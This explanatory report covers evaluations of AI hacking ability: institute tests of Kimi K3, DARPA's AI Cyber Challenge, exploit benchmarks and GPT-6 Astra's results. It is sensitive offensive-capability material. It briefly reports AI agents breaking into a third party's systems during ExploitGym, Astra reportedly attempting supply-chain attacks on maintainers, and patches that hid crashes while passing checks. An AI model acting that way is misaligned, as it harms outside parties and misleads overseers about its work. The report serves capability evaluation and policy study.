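CAISI kept its access to American models. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models.

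OpenAI and Anthropic also helped by turning off the filters that normally surround their models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) compared the Chinese model with Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, all without such filters. The models still had their own refusal training.

### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The two institutes published a joint assessment of the model on 23 July, after the release but four days before the deadline for the weights. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall them.

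This time the institutes presented one set of results instead of two. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two tests, both much harder than most of the tasks from 2024. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code, and awards credit for each stage of an exploit. The Last Ones is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

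| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Vulnerabilities exploited to the point of running the attacker's code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

The 76 per cent figure comes from the assessment's chart, as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking, scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network on average.

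The error bars on the ExploitBench chart show 95 per cent confidence intervals. The 2024 reports used one standard error either side of the score, which makes a result look about twice as precise. The gap on ExploitBench is far too large to be due to chance. The success rate on the simulated network is much less certain, because the model completed the attack in only one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* noted that the run did not show how reliably the model could attack real companies.

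Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, accept the assessment with two caveats. First, the American models were tested without their usual filters, so ordinary customers cannot use the versions that were compared. Second, Kimi K3's overall hacking score has a wide margin of error because it is based on ExploitBench alone. Even that margin may be too narrow, because it cannot account for the possibility that Kimi K3 is better at other kinds of hacking than at writing browser exploits.

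Woodward and Rogoyski also conclude that the gap between open-weight and closed models is narrowing, but the ExploitBench scores do not support this. In CAISI's report of 8 July, GLM-5.2 scored 36 percentage points below the best American model shown. In a second report two weeks later, Kimi K3 scored 44 points below the American average. The set-ups may have differed, since GLM-5.2's score rose from 21 to 24 per cent between the two reports. The British institute's estimate of the gap in months is better evidence of narrowing, as it rests on a wider range of tests.

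Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. That finding matters less for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards.

### Short access and private tasks

Critics of these tests object that the institutes get little time with each model, do not publish the tasks and need the developers' consent. In the 2024 reports, the institutes acknowledged that they had "a limited period of access" and said they expected real users to find ways of getting more out of the models. The British institute wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's ability. AISI later spent two weeks working on one model's tools and instructions, and this raised the model's success rate by more than most of the differences between models in the 2024 reports. A short test can therefore easily miss some of a model's ability. Testing again after release, as both institutes planned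 to do, partly addresses this problem.

The institutes have the better argument on unpublished tasks. AISI keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results, and private tasks are less likely to turn up in a model's training data. In the first joint report, models did slightly worse on the private tasks than on the public ones. Leaked answers would produce such a gap, but the numbers were small and the two sets differed in difficulty. However, outsiders cannot rerun the British tasks to settle o1's score, as they can with Cybench. Using both kinds of test was a sensible compromise, although models soon saturated Cybench.

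The institutes' dependence on developers' consent is harder to defend. The developer of a closed model decides whether the institutes get access, when, and to which version, whereas CAISI downloaded the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without asking anyone. When the institutes tested Kimi K3, its weights were not yet public, and they ran only some of their tests because of the way the model was hosted. UK AISI planned to test it on the institute's usual tasks and networks once the weights were released.

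The institutes reply that they were never meant to be regulators. AISI calls itself "a secondary check", and a developer may well be more open with a tester that cannot punish it. The growing number of agreements is consistent with this. But the arrangement works only as long as every leading developer finds it worthwhile, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to leave.

### Proposals to make testing compulsory

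Several proposals in the US Congress would make voluntary testing mandatory. A bipartisan bill released in June 2026 would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If the government could block releases, the secrecy of the tasks would become a more serious problem, because a company could be prevented from releasing a model over a test it was not allowed to see.

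Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported the next day that consensus was hard to reach and that Trump still opposed regulation. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that included a federal role in testing.

The US government can already force a model off the market by other means. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. The order relied on export law and did not require any test, but developers deciding whether to cooperate with the department's testers now know it has this power.

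## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

In 2023 DARPA launched a second contest for automatic systems, the AI Cyber Challenge, together with ARPA-H, the US agency for health research. The systems could use language models, and their targets were real open-source projects rather than the small, purpose-built programs used in 2016. They earned points for finding and repairing flaws. The 2016 finalists had attacked each other's copies of the programs, but the new contest gave no points for attacking opponents. The rules required teams to publish their systems as open source.

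Forty-two teams entered, and a semifinal in August 2024 cut them to seven, which DARPA (2024) named. Each of the seven received $2 million. The final opened on 26 June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours, and no one was allowed to intervene. DARPA announced the results in August 2025.

### Planted flaws in real projects

Organisers and members of three finalist teams, including the winner, wrote *SoK*, the fullest account of the final. The scored tasks came from 24 projects, including curl, a download tool, and Wireshark, which inspects network traffic. The organisers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. They wrote most of them by hand, basing them on old vulnerabilities, so that the answers would not be in any model's training data. Planted flaws can be easier to find than accidental ones, but the systems could also score points for accidental ones.

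In 16 of the 48 tasks, a system received a whole project and had 12 hours to search it for flaws. In the other 32, it also received a recent change to the code and had six hours to find any flaw the change introduced.

Every scored project came with harnesses, small programs that pass an input straight to one part of the software. To prove a flaw, a system had to supply an input that reliably made a harness crash. For the museum's badge printer, a harness might pass the 300-letter name directly to the copying step, so the system would not have to work out how a visitor could get it there.

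A patch had to leave the program working, which the organisers checked with functional tests. It also had to prevent the crash for every input that any team or the organisers had found to trigger the flaw, so a patch that blocked only one input would probably fail. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) also banned unrealistic repairs. For example, if a program released the same piece of memory twice, a system could not fix it by deleting every instruction that releases memory.

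### Points for speed and accuracy

A proof was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. The organisers also sent out 13 bug reports, five of them false, and a system earned up to 1 point for judging a report correctly. These point values fell steadily to half their starting level by the deadline. A system could link a proof to its patch in a "bundle", which added half their combined points if the match was right and subtracted points if it was wrong.

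The total for each task was then multiplied by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of the system's submissions that were accurate. Suppose a system proves the badge printer's flaw at once, for 2 points, and patches it halfway through the time allowed, for 4.5. A correct bundle adds 3.25, making 9.75. If the system also sends in three patches that fix nothing, half its submissions are wrong, the multiplier is 0.94 and it still gets 9.1 points. Guessing was cheap unless a system did a great deal of it.

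### The results

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 (86 per cent) of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43 (68 per cent). DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, so early news reports, such as CyberScoop's, give the rates as 77 and 61 per cent.

In the semifinal, the systems found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 25 per cent. The patching rate may have risen in the final partly because the rules changed. In the semifinal, a patch counted only if the same system had also proved that the flaw existed.

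The totals for the final combine seven systems, and no single system came close to 54. The table draws on *SoK* and on the winner's technical report, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025). The flaws counted as proved may include a few real ones as well as planted ones.

| Team | Score | Flaws proved | Correct patches | Total spending | Spent on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 | $29,400 |
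| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 | $21,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 | $11,500 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 | $2,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 | $600 |

The ranking is a poor measure of how well each system found flaws. 42-b3yond-6ug proved almost as many as the winner but came sixth, largely because a bug kept it from submitting most of its patches. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but then stopped scoring, most likely because Wireshark's compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central machine ran out of memory. Mayhem won in 2016 despite stalling, but in 2025 a system earned no points while it was stalled. Team Atlanta's system scored in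 every phase of the final, and *SoK* attributes most of the gap in scores to this kind of stability.

Theori was the only team that lost prize money because of inaccuracy. Its penalty of 16.3 points moved it from second place to third, which reduced its prize from $3 million to $1.5 million. Team Atlanta won the first prize of $4 million.

DARPA counted 18 real flaws, six in C and 12 in Java, and 11 patches for them, all in Java. *SoK*, a later paper based on the contest database, reports 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Every team found at least one real flaw.

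DARPA said the systems had analysed 54 million lines of code, but the 24 projects contain only about 9.6 million lines in total. DARPA presumably counted a project's lines again for each task that used it. Wireshark, for example, has 4.9 million lines and appeared in seven tasks.

The other figure is an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as one successful proof, patch, report judgement or bundle, and puts total spending at $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes. *SoK*'s accuracy tables imply only about 430 once duplicates are removed, or roughly $830 each. Duplicate proofs probably explain most of the difference, since Lacrosse alone produced more than 1,200 for a single flaw. Neither the $152 nor the $830 includes the cost of two years of development.

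### How much the language models added

To gauge how difficult the contest was, *SoK* tested an ordinary fuzzer, with no language model, on the planted flaws. The fuzzer had 16 processor cores and up to six hours per harness, and a flaw counted as solved if any of three runs found it. It solved 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of 40 in C. It solved only 4 of 23 in Java, partly because the Java programs expected inputs with more complicated structure.

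Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzer had missed, 22 different flaws in all. Plain fuzzing could therefore find the other 32 of the 54 flaws that the teams found, or 59 per cent. The fuzzer had an advantage, because the researchers ran it only on harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, while the competing systems had to search every harness. The organisers had also deliberately made many of the C flaws easy to find, to test patching and the removal of duplicates.

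Language models probably contributed most to finding the other 22 flaws. Three teams used little more than standard fuzzing and language models, and all three found several flaws that the fuzzer alone had missed. The models could read the source code to work out what kind of input was needed, such as a valid spreadsheet or a compressed file, which random changes would almost never produce. Most teams had the model write a short Python script to generate the input instead of writing the input directly. Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in tasks that showed the system a recent change to the code, so the models did best when they had a strong hint about where to look. They still failed on flaws that required long calculations, including one that could be triggered only by input encrypted in a particular way.

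This is circumstantial evidence, because nobody reran the systems with their language models switched off. Kim and colleagues report that one module produced 84 of the winner's 118 verified proofs, but that module combined a fuzzer with six ways of generating inputs, several of them built on language models, so the count doesn't show how much the language models contributed. The best evidence for older methods comes from 42-b3yond-6ug, which relied mainly on conventional fuzzing. It proved 41 flaws with $1,100 worth of language-model use, while the winner proved 43 with $29,400 worth. Only one finalist, Team Atlanta's system, used symbolic execution, which almost every contestant had used in 2016.

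Patching depended much more heavily on language models. All seven teams used them to write repairs, and Team Atlanta ran eight different patching agents so that one might succeed where others failed.

### Patches that pass every test

A patch that stopped the crash was not necessarily correct, as in Meta's AutoPatchBench trial. Team Atlanta gives the example of wrapping a Java program's entry point in code that catches every error, so the program no longer visibly fails.

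*SoK* measured how often incorrect patches pass automatic checks, using two simpler patching agents, one taken from Team Atlanta's system and the other Claude Code. Each agent received a crashing input for every planted flaw. Claude Code's patches for 53 flaws passed all the checks, but two experts who read them judged 20 to be wrong. They judged 26 of the other agent's 57 passing patches to be wrong. Some patches stopped an endless loop after an arbitrary number of iterations. One left an image with the wrong colours along its edges, which the project's tests didn't detect.

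Team Atlanta, the winner, and Trail of Bits did better in the contest, with 16 and 21 per cent of their counted patches failing, respectively. Testing each patch against several crashing inputs seems to have helped. A maintainer would still have had to review Team Atlanta's patches to avoid accepting bad ones.

### The two contests compared

| | Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016 final | AI Cyber Challenge, 2025 final |
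|---|---|---|
| Target | 82 small programs for a purpose-built operating system, supplied as binaries | 24 open-source projects in C and Java, supplied as source code |
| Autonomy | Nine hours without human help | About 143 hours without human help |
| Scoring | Keeping programs working and secure, and exploiting opponents | Proofs, patches and judgements of bug reports, adjusted for speed and accuracy |
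| Evidence of success | Control of two registers, or theft of secret data | A repeatable crash, or a patch that stops every known crash |
| Known weaknesses | Doing nothing would have come third | No exploits required; breakdowns hid ability; a plain fuzzer could find over half the planted flaws |

The second contest was about defence, but attackers also have to find a flaw and produce an input that triggers it. They can download open-source code as easily as maintainers can. The tasks built around a recent code change are especially relevant to attack, because a system that does well on them might also be able to use a new patch to attack unpatched machines, as in the 2008 research on patch-based exploits.

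The contest did not test whether a system could break into those machines. The 2025 systems never had to turn a crash into control of a program, a step at which Mechanical Phish had failed more often than it succeeded in 2016. This step may be short for some Java flaws, such as those that let an attacker's text become part of a command, but it rarely is for memory flaws in C. Because the contest used harnesses, the systems also did not have to get an input to the flawed code from outside, and they never had to move through a network. Success in 2025 is good evidence that a system can find and prove flaws, but little evidence that it can carry out the rest of an attack.

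### The released systems in 2026

All seven teams published their systems. In March 2026, Chin, Kim and colleagues reported in *OSS-CRS* that hardly anyone outside the original teams could use them, because each had been built for a cloud environment that shut down after the contest. The winning system needed more than 20 cloud machines. However, the researchers' survey lists standalone versions from three teams and instructions for running a fourth system locally.

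Chin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the winning system, built a common framework that runs on local machines and ported that system to it. When run on eight open-source projects, the ported system found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. By then some maintainers had more bug reports than they could handle. curl, one of the contest's targets, had closed its bug bounty after a flood of unconfirmed AI-written reports, so a system that supplies a working proof and a patch is clearly useful.

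The team that came fourth rebuilt its system with newer models. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *FuzzingBrain V2* that the rebuilt system found 36 of the final's 40 planted C flaws, while a plain fuzzer found 30. The team had already competed on those flaws, so the score is weaker evidence of the system's ability than a score on new flaws would be. The system also found 29 previously unknown flaws in 12 open-source projects, all of which the maintainers confirmed and fixed.

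## Tests on flaws in real software, 2024 to 2026

The organisers of DARPA's second contest planted flaws in real projects, while other testers have used flaws that programmers made by accident. In these other tests, a system must do one of four things: reproduce a known flaw, build a working exploit for it, find a flaw nobody knows about, or combine several flaws to break into a target with all its defences switched on.

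Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the next. Any overlong name crashes the museum's badge printer, but taking control of it requires a carefully built one. An agent that can write the exploit might still never find the flaw unaided among millions of lines of code. If the badge program runs in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, the exploit gives the attacker control of very little until they find a second flaw that lets them escape the sandbox.

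### Reproducing known flaws

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) turned 1,507 old flaws from 188 open-source projects into tasks. All the flaws came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. The agent receives the unrepaired code and a short description of the flaw. It must produce an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one, which shows that it hit the right flaw. An open-ended version of the test omits the description, and easier versions add the location of the crash or the patch. The paper cites an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report.

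At launch in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result, 17.9 per cent. GPT-5, released two months later, scored 7.7 per cent, or 22.0 per cent when it could reason at length. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached 51 per cent, according to a summary page titled *CyberGym*, and Mythos Preview reached 83.1 per cent in April 2026. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, argued that the industry should move on to something harder.

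Scores had little room left to improve. Epoch AI judged about 5 per cent of the descriptions too vague to identify the flaw, and cited Anthropic's finding that the best models produced some crash in more than 95 per cent of tasks. Many of the remaining failures were therefore probably crashes caused by a flaw other than the one described.

Wang and colleagues checked 139 of the more recent flaws to see whether models had memorised the old ones, and found no strong effect. The result is reassuring about the models of 2025, but it doesn't cover models whose training data ends after all these flaws became public.

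### From a crash to an exploit

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, March 2025) came from the group whose GPT-4 agent had exploited 13 of 15 known flaws a year earlier. It tested agents on 40 flaws in web applications, and an agent succeeded if it achieved any of eight kinds of harm, such as reading protected files. The best agents exploited up to 13 per cent of the flaws at launch, but about two-thirds in CAISI's later tests. OpenAI ran a harder version of 34 of the tasks, without the description or the source code, so the agent had to find each flaw before exploiting it. OpenAI retired the test as saturated in September 2026.

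Two tests published in May 2026 were much harder. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) introduced the first, the browser test that the British and American institutes later gave to Kimi K3. David Brumley, whose company had built Mayhem, co-wrote the paper. The test uses 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's engine for running web code. V8 is a difficult target, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each such flaw against the version in use.

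The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw, its patch, and vulnerable and repaired copies of V8, but no input that triggers the flaw. It has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limited turns rather than time or money because providers differ greatly in speed and price. V8's normal defences stay on, including its own sandbox.

The benchmark divides exploitation into 16 achievements, grouped into five levels. A program checks each achievement using secrets that change on every run, so an agent can't pass by claiming success or repeating an old answer. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each level in at least one of three runs. It lists the top level's two achievements separately.

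| Level reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 5 |
| Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Got information from, or access to, memory outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
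| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the test had counted only crashes, GPT-5.5 would have scored nearly three-quarters as high as Mythos Preview. At the top level, Mythos Preview's count was 18 and GPT-5.5's was zero. The other models did not seem to fail for lack of turns, since many runs stalled with plenty left. The scaffold mattered somewhat more. In OpenAI's own coding agent, GPT-5.5 exploited one flaw far enough to run its own code. Messages urging the model to keep going or submit its work raised GPT-5.5's count at the third level from 13 to 22. The same messages halved Gemini's count from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors.

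*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Anthropic's Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), reports a total of 21 flaws for Mythos Preview, including the runs with these messages. For one flaw, the known exploits worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had once discussed the same plan but dismissed it as too complex.

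### Fewer clues, weaker defences

The second test, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), is much larger. It contains 898 known flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives an input that triggers the flaw, so it begins where a successful *CyberGym* run ends. It does not get the patch, and in the main test it has one attempt of up to two hours, with standard defences switched off.

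The agent gets no partial credit. To succeed, it must retrieve a flag that only code running with forbidden privileges can read. Another agent then reads the record of the run and judges whether the exploit used the intended flaw. The researchers checked two such judges against human experts on 58 runs. One agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

| Model | Flags captured | Captured through the intended flaw | Of those, still solved with defences on |
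|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |

The last column matters most for judging danger to an up-to-date computer. Its defences include address randomisation, one of the protections that AEG had left aside in 2011. They stopped all of the weaker models' exploits and more than two-thirds, but not all, of Mythos Preview's.

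The second column shows that the agents sometimes captured flags by using a flaw other than the one assigned. Mythos Preview captured 69 flags this way, and GPT-5.5 captured 90. Often the agent noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. In a few cases it decided that the assigned flaw was useless and looked elsewhere. In these runs, a test of exploitation also became a test of finding flaws, although the agents may have already known some of the flaws because the software was old.

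Mythos Preview succeeded at 157 tasks, or 17 per cent of the total, but nobody knows how many of the tasks are possible. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws allow an attacker to run code with defences turned off. On that estimate, Mythos Preview solved about a quarter of the solvable tasks. It also continued to add successes when the researchers extended the time limit to six hours, whereas Opus 4.6 had made nearly all its progress in the first half hour.

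This also helps explain why Mythos Preview exploited 44 per cent of the V8 flaws in *ExploitBench* with defences on, but only 21 per cent of those in *ExploitGym* with defences off. The flaws in *ExploitBench* are known, or strongly suspected, to be exploitable, and the agent also got the patch and three attempts. Neither percentage measures how often the model can exploit Chrome flaws in general.

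By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 42.4 per cent on a revised set of 869 *ExploitGym* tasks, compared with 30.3 per cent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The revised version keeps the agent offline throughout. Agents working on *ExploitGym* had earlier broken into a third party's systems, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)).

### Why Astra scored 100 per cent and then 39

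Less than four months after *ExploitBench* appeared, Astra scored 100 per cent on it, compared with 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

OpenAI suspected that Astra had an unfair advantage, because its training data could include old flaws and discussions of them. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0 per cent on this set and Sol scored 5.5 per cent. Sol's score rose to 11.5 per cent when OpenAI relaxed the limit on turns.

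Memorised answers are one possible reason for Astra's drop, and there is direct evidence that memory played some part. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, the one for which Mythos Preview had written its unusually reliable exploit. Astra instead recalled a different known flaw and used that to run its own code. This counted as complete success because *ExploitBench* has no judge to check which flaw an exploit used. OpenAI gives no count of such cases, but the *ExploitGym* results suggest they might not be rare. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, called the result impressive but weaker evidence that Astra could solve an unfamiliar problem.

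The newer tasks may also be harder. They require the agent to run code both in V8 alone and in official Chrome releases, and OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow this. If only 12 allowed it, for example, the highest possible score would be 60 per cent.

The scoring probably accounts for some of the gap too. The 100 per cent score takes the best of five attempts at each flaw. OpenAI does not explain how it calculated the 39 per cent, but 39 per cent of 20 flaws is 7.8, so the figure must be an average of some kind. If Astra had a 39 per cent chance of success on every attempt at every flaw, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts would be 92 per cent (1 − 0.61⁵). The true figure would be lower, because some flaws are harder than others and some may be impossible. Still, much of the apparent fall could come from comparing a best-of-five score with an average.

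Several checks would help separate these explanations:

- OpenAI could score both sets in the same way, with the same targets and number of attempts. Any gap that closed would have come from the method.
- Human experts could try to exploit the 20 recent flaws, to establish which ones allow it.
- A judge like *ExploitGym*'s could remove successes on the old set that relied on a different flaw.
- Testers could compare flaws of similar difficulty from just before and just after the end of a model's training data. A sudden fall at that date would point to memory.

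Comparing the two models on the recent flaws is more reliable than comparing Astra's two scores, because neither model is likely to have memorised the answers. Astra's score was more than three times Sol's better figure. During these runs Astra also found two zero-days in the software and used them in its exploits. OpenAI said it was disclosing both to the maintainers.

### Finding flaws nobody knew about

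When a test uses previously unknown flaws, a model cannot rely on published answers it has memorized. However, the tester has no full list of the flaws to check against, so they can confirm the ones a system finds but usually cannot know which ones it missed.

Google Project Zero (2024) described how Big Sleep, the successor to Naptime, found a flaw in SQLite using Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team gave Big Sleep recent changes to the code and asked it to look for related mistakes that might remain. This is easier than an open-ended search, because a past mistake suggests where to look for the next one. The flaw it found was only loosely related to the change it started from.

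The agent produced an input that crashed the program, which made the flaw easy to confirm. SQLite's developers fixed it on the day they received the report, before the flaw had reached an official release. The team considered the flaw exploitable, but the agent demonstrated only a crash. The team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

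Google's regular fuzzing of SQLite had missed the flaw that Big Sleep found, but that fuzzing had left out the faulty component. The team's own 150 processor-hours of fuzzing also missed it, using a fuzzer poorly suited to database commands. The team thought that a fuzzer built for the particular target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. The team reported one find without saying how many searches had failed, so a success rate can't be calculated.

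The *CyberGym* researchers found ten previously unknown flaws (zero-days) by accident, when some inputs that their agents had written to reproduce old flaws also crashed the latest versions of the software. They then ran agents on 431 open-source projects without describing any flaw, which brought the total to 34. Maintainers had fixed ten by the time of publication. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) extends the benchmark to cover the whole process from discovery to patch.

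### Mythos Preview and the smaller models

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it based its claims about the model's hacking ability mainly on tests against real software. Cheng and colleagues explain that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough, so the company had the model search for zero-days and build exploits for them. Some of the flaws had survived for years in heavily tested programs. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in credits to search their own code.

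A working exploit is good confirmation that a flaw is real, because a false alarm cannot give anyone control of a program. This may be why Cloudflare, one of the partners, reported few false alarms. Among the other partners, Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite security researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

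Epoch AI also found an increase in public records. Serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But the organisations were spending far more on searching for flaws, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of them.

The start-up AISLE made a stronger version of this objection. It claimed that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. If so, finding flaws did not depend on having the newest model, and defenders could run many cheap ones in parallel. The strength of this argument depends on how closely recognising a flaw resembles finding one. A small model that receives a short piece of code known to contain a flaw does not have to do most of the search. It would also need to avoid flagging sound code, or its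 users would get too many false alarms. A fair comparison would give both models the same whole projects and the same budget, and count false alarms as well as flaws found.

The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, had already used several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview was tried. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. This supports the view that older models were already good at finding flaws, though the evidence comes from a single project that may have had few flaws left to find.

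Epoch AI considered the size of any advance in finding flaws unclear. That objection does not apply to exploits, where *ExploitBench* put Mythos Preview far ahead.

### FrontierCyber

FrontierCyber, a test by the security company Irregular, gives agents goals to achieve on current software and devices. It has no planted flaws or mapped-out routes, so an agent may have to discover a zero-day or work out how to exploit a known flaw in a realistic set-up. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

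| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels do not match the results very well. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on the lowest three levels. Irregular assigned the labels by predicting how difficult each target would be, which is hard to do without a known route to the goal.

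The score of zero on the elite challenges is also less conclusive than it looks, because there were only seven of them. A model with a 25 per cent chance of solving each would fail all seven about 13 per cent of the time. The result is therefore consistent with a model that sometimes solves elite challenges, though not with one that usually does.

Astra's successes included several zero-days. One let an attacker run commands on a server through a widely used open-source database program, and Irregular reproduced the flaw in the latest release. Another let a phone app change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. A third gave control of part of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which a real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape. Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

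OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench also used mostly unknown flaws, in software similar to some the company runs. Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets and Sol broke one.

### Chains against hardened targets

OpenAI's own experts reported that Astra succeeded against hardened targets, which Irregular had not seen it do. This success contributed to OpenAI's decision to rate Astra's hacking ability as critical. The experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. They could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the search.

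After 29 hours, Astra had found several zero-days and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to turn an ordinary user's access into full control within 12 hours.

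These results do not contradict Irregular's, because the targets were different and Irregular's agents had no access to the public internet. OpenAI describes successes on a few targets it chose, which shows that Astra can do this at least sometimes, but not how often. OpenAI has withheld the names of the products while their makers work on fixes, so outsiders cannot yet judge how hard the targets were.

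## Simulated networks, from The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Breaking into a browser or an operating system gives an attacker one machine. In the museum example, an attacker who controls the badge computer is still several steps away from the list of donors. Cyber ranges test whether an agent can chain such steps.

AISI turned to ranges because even its expert CTF tasks tested skills in isolation, whereas a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines. Single tasks were also becoming too easy. Cybench was already saturated, and Sperisen and colleagues thought CTF tests in general might be close to it. The security company Irregular built its own test around whole attacks. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often did well on single tasks but failed when they had to put them in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests understate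 the risk, but they would seem to overstate it, because hiding these failures makes a model look more capable than it is.

In a long chain of steps, a small gain in reliability can produce a large jump in completed attacks. An agent with a 95 per cent chance of getting through each of 32 steps, and no retries, has a 19 per cent chance (0.95³²) of getting through all of them. At 99 per cent per step, the chance is 72 per cent. Real agents can usually retry, which helps with unlucky failures but not with a step that the agent cannot do at all.

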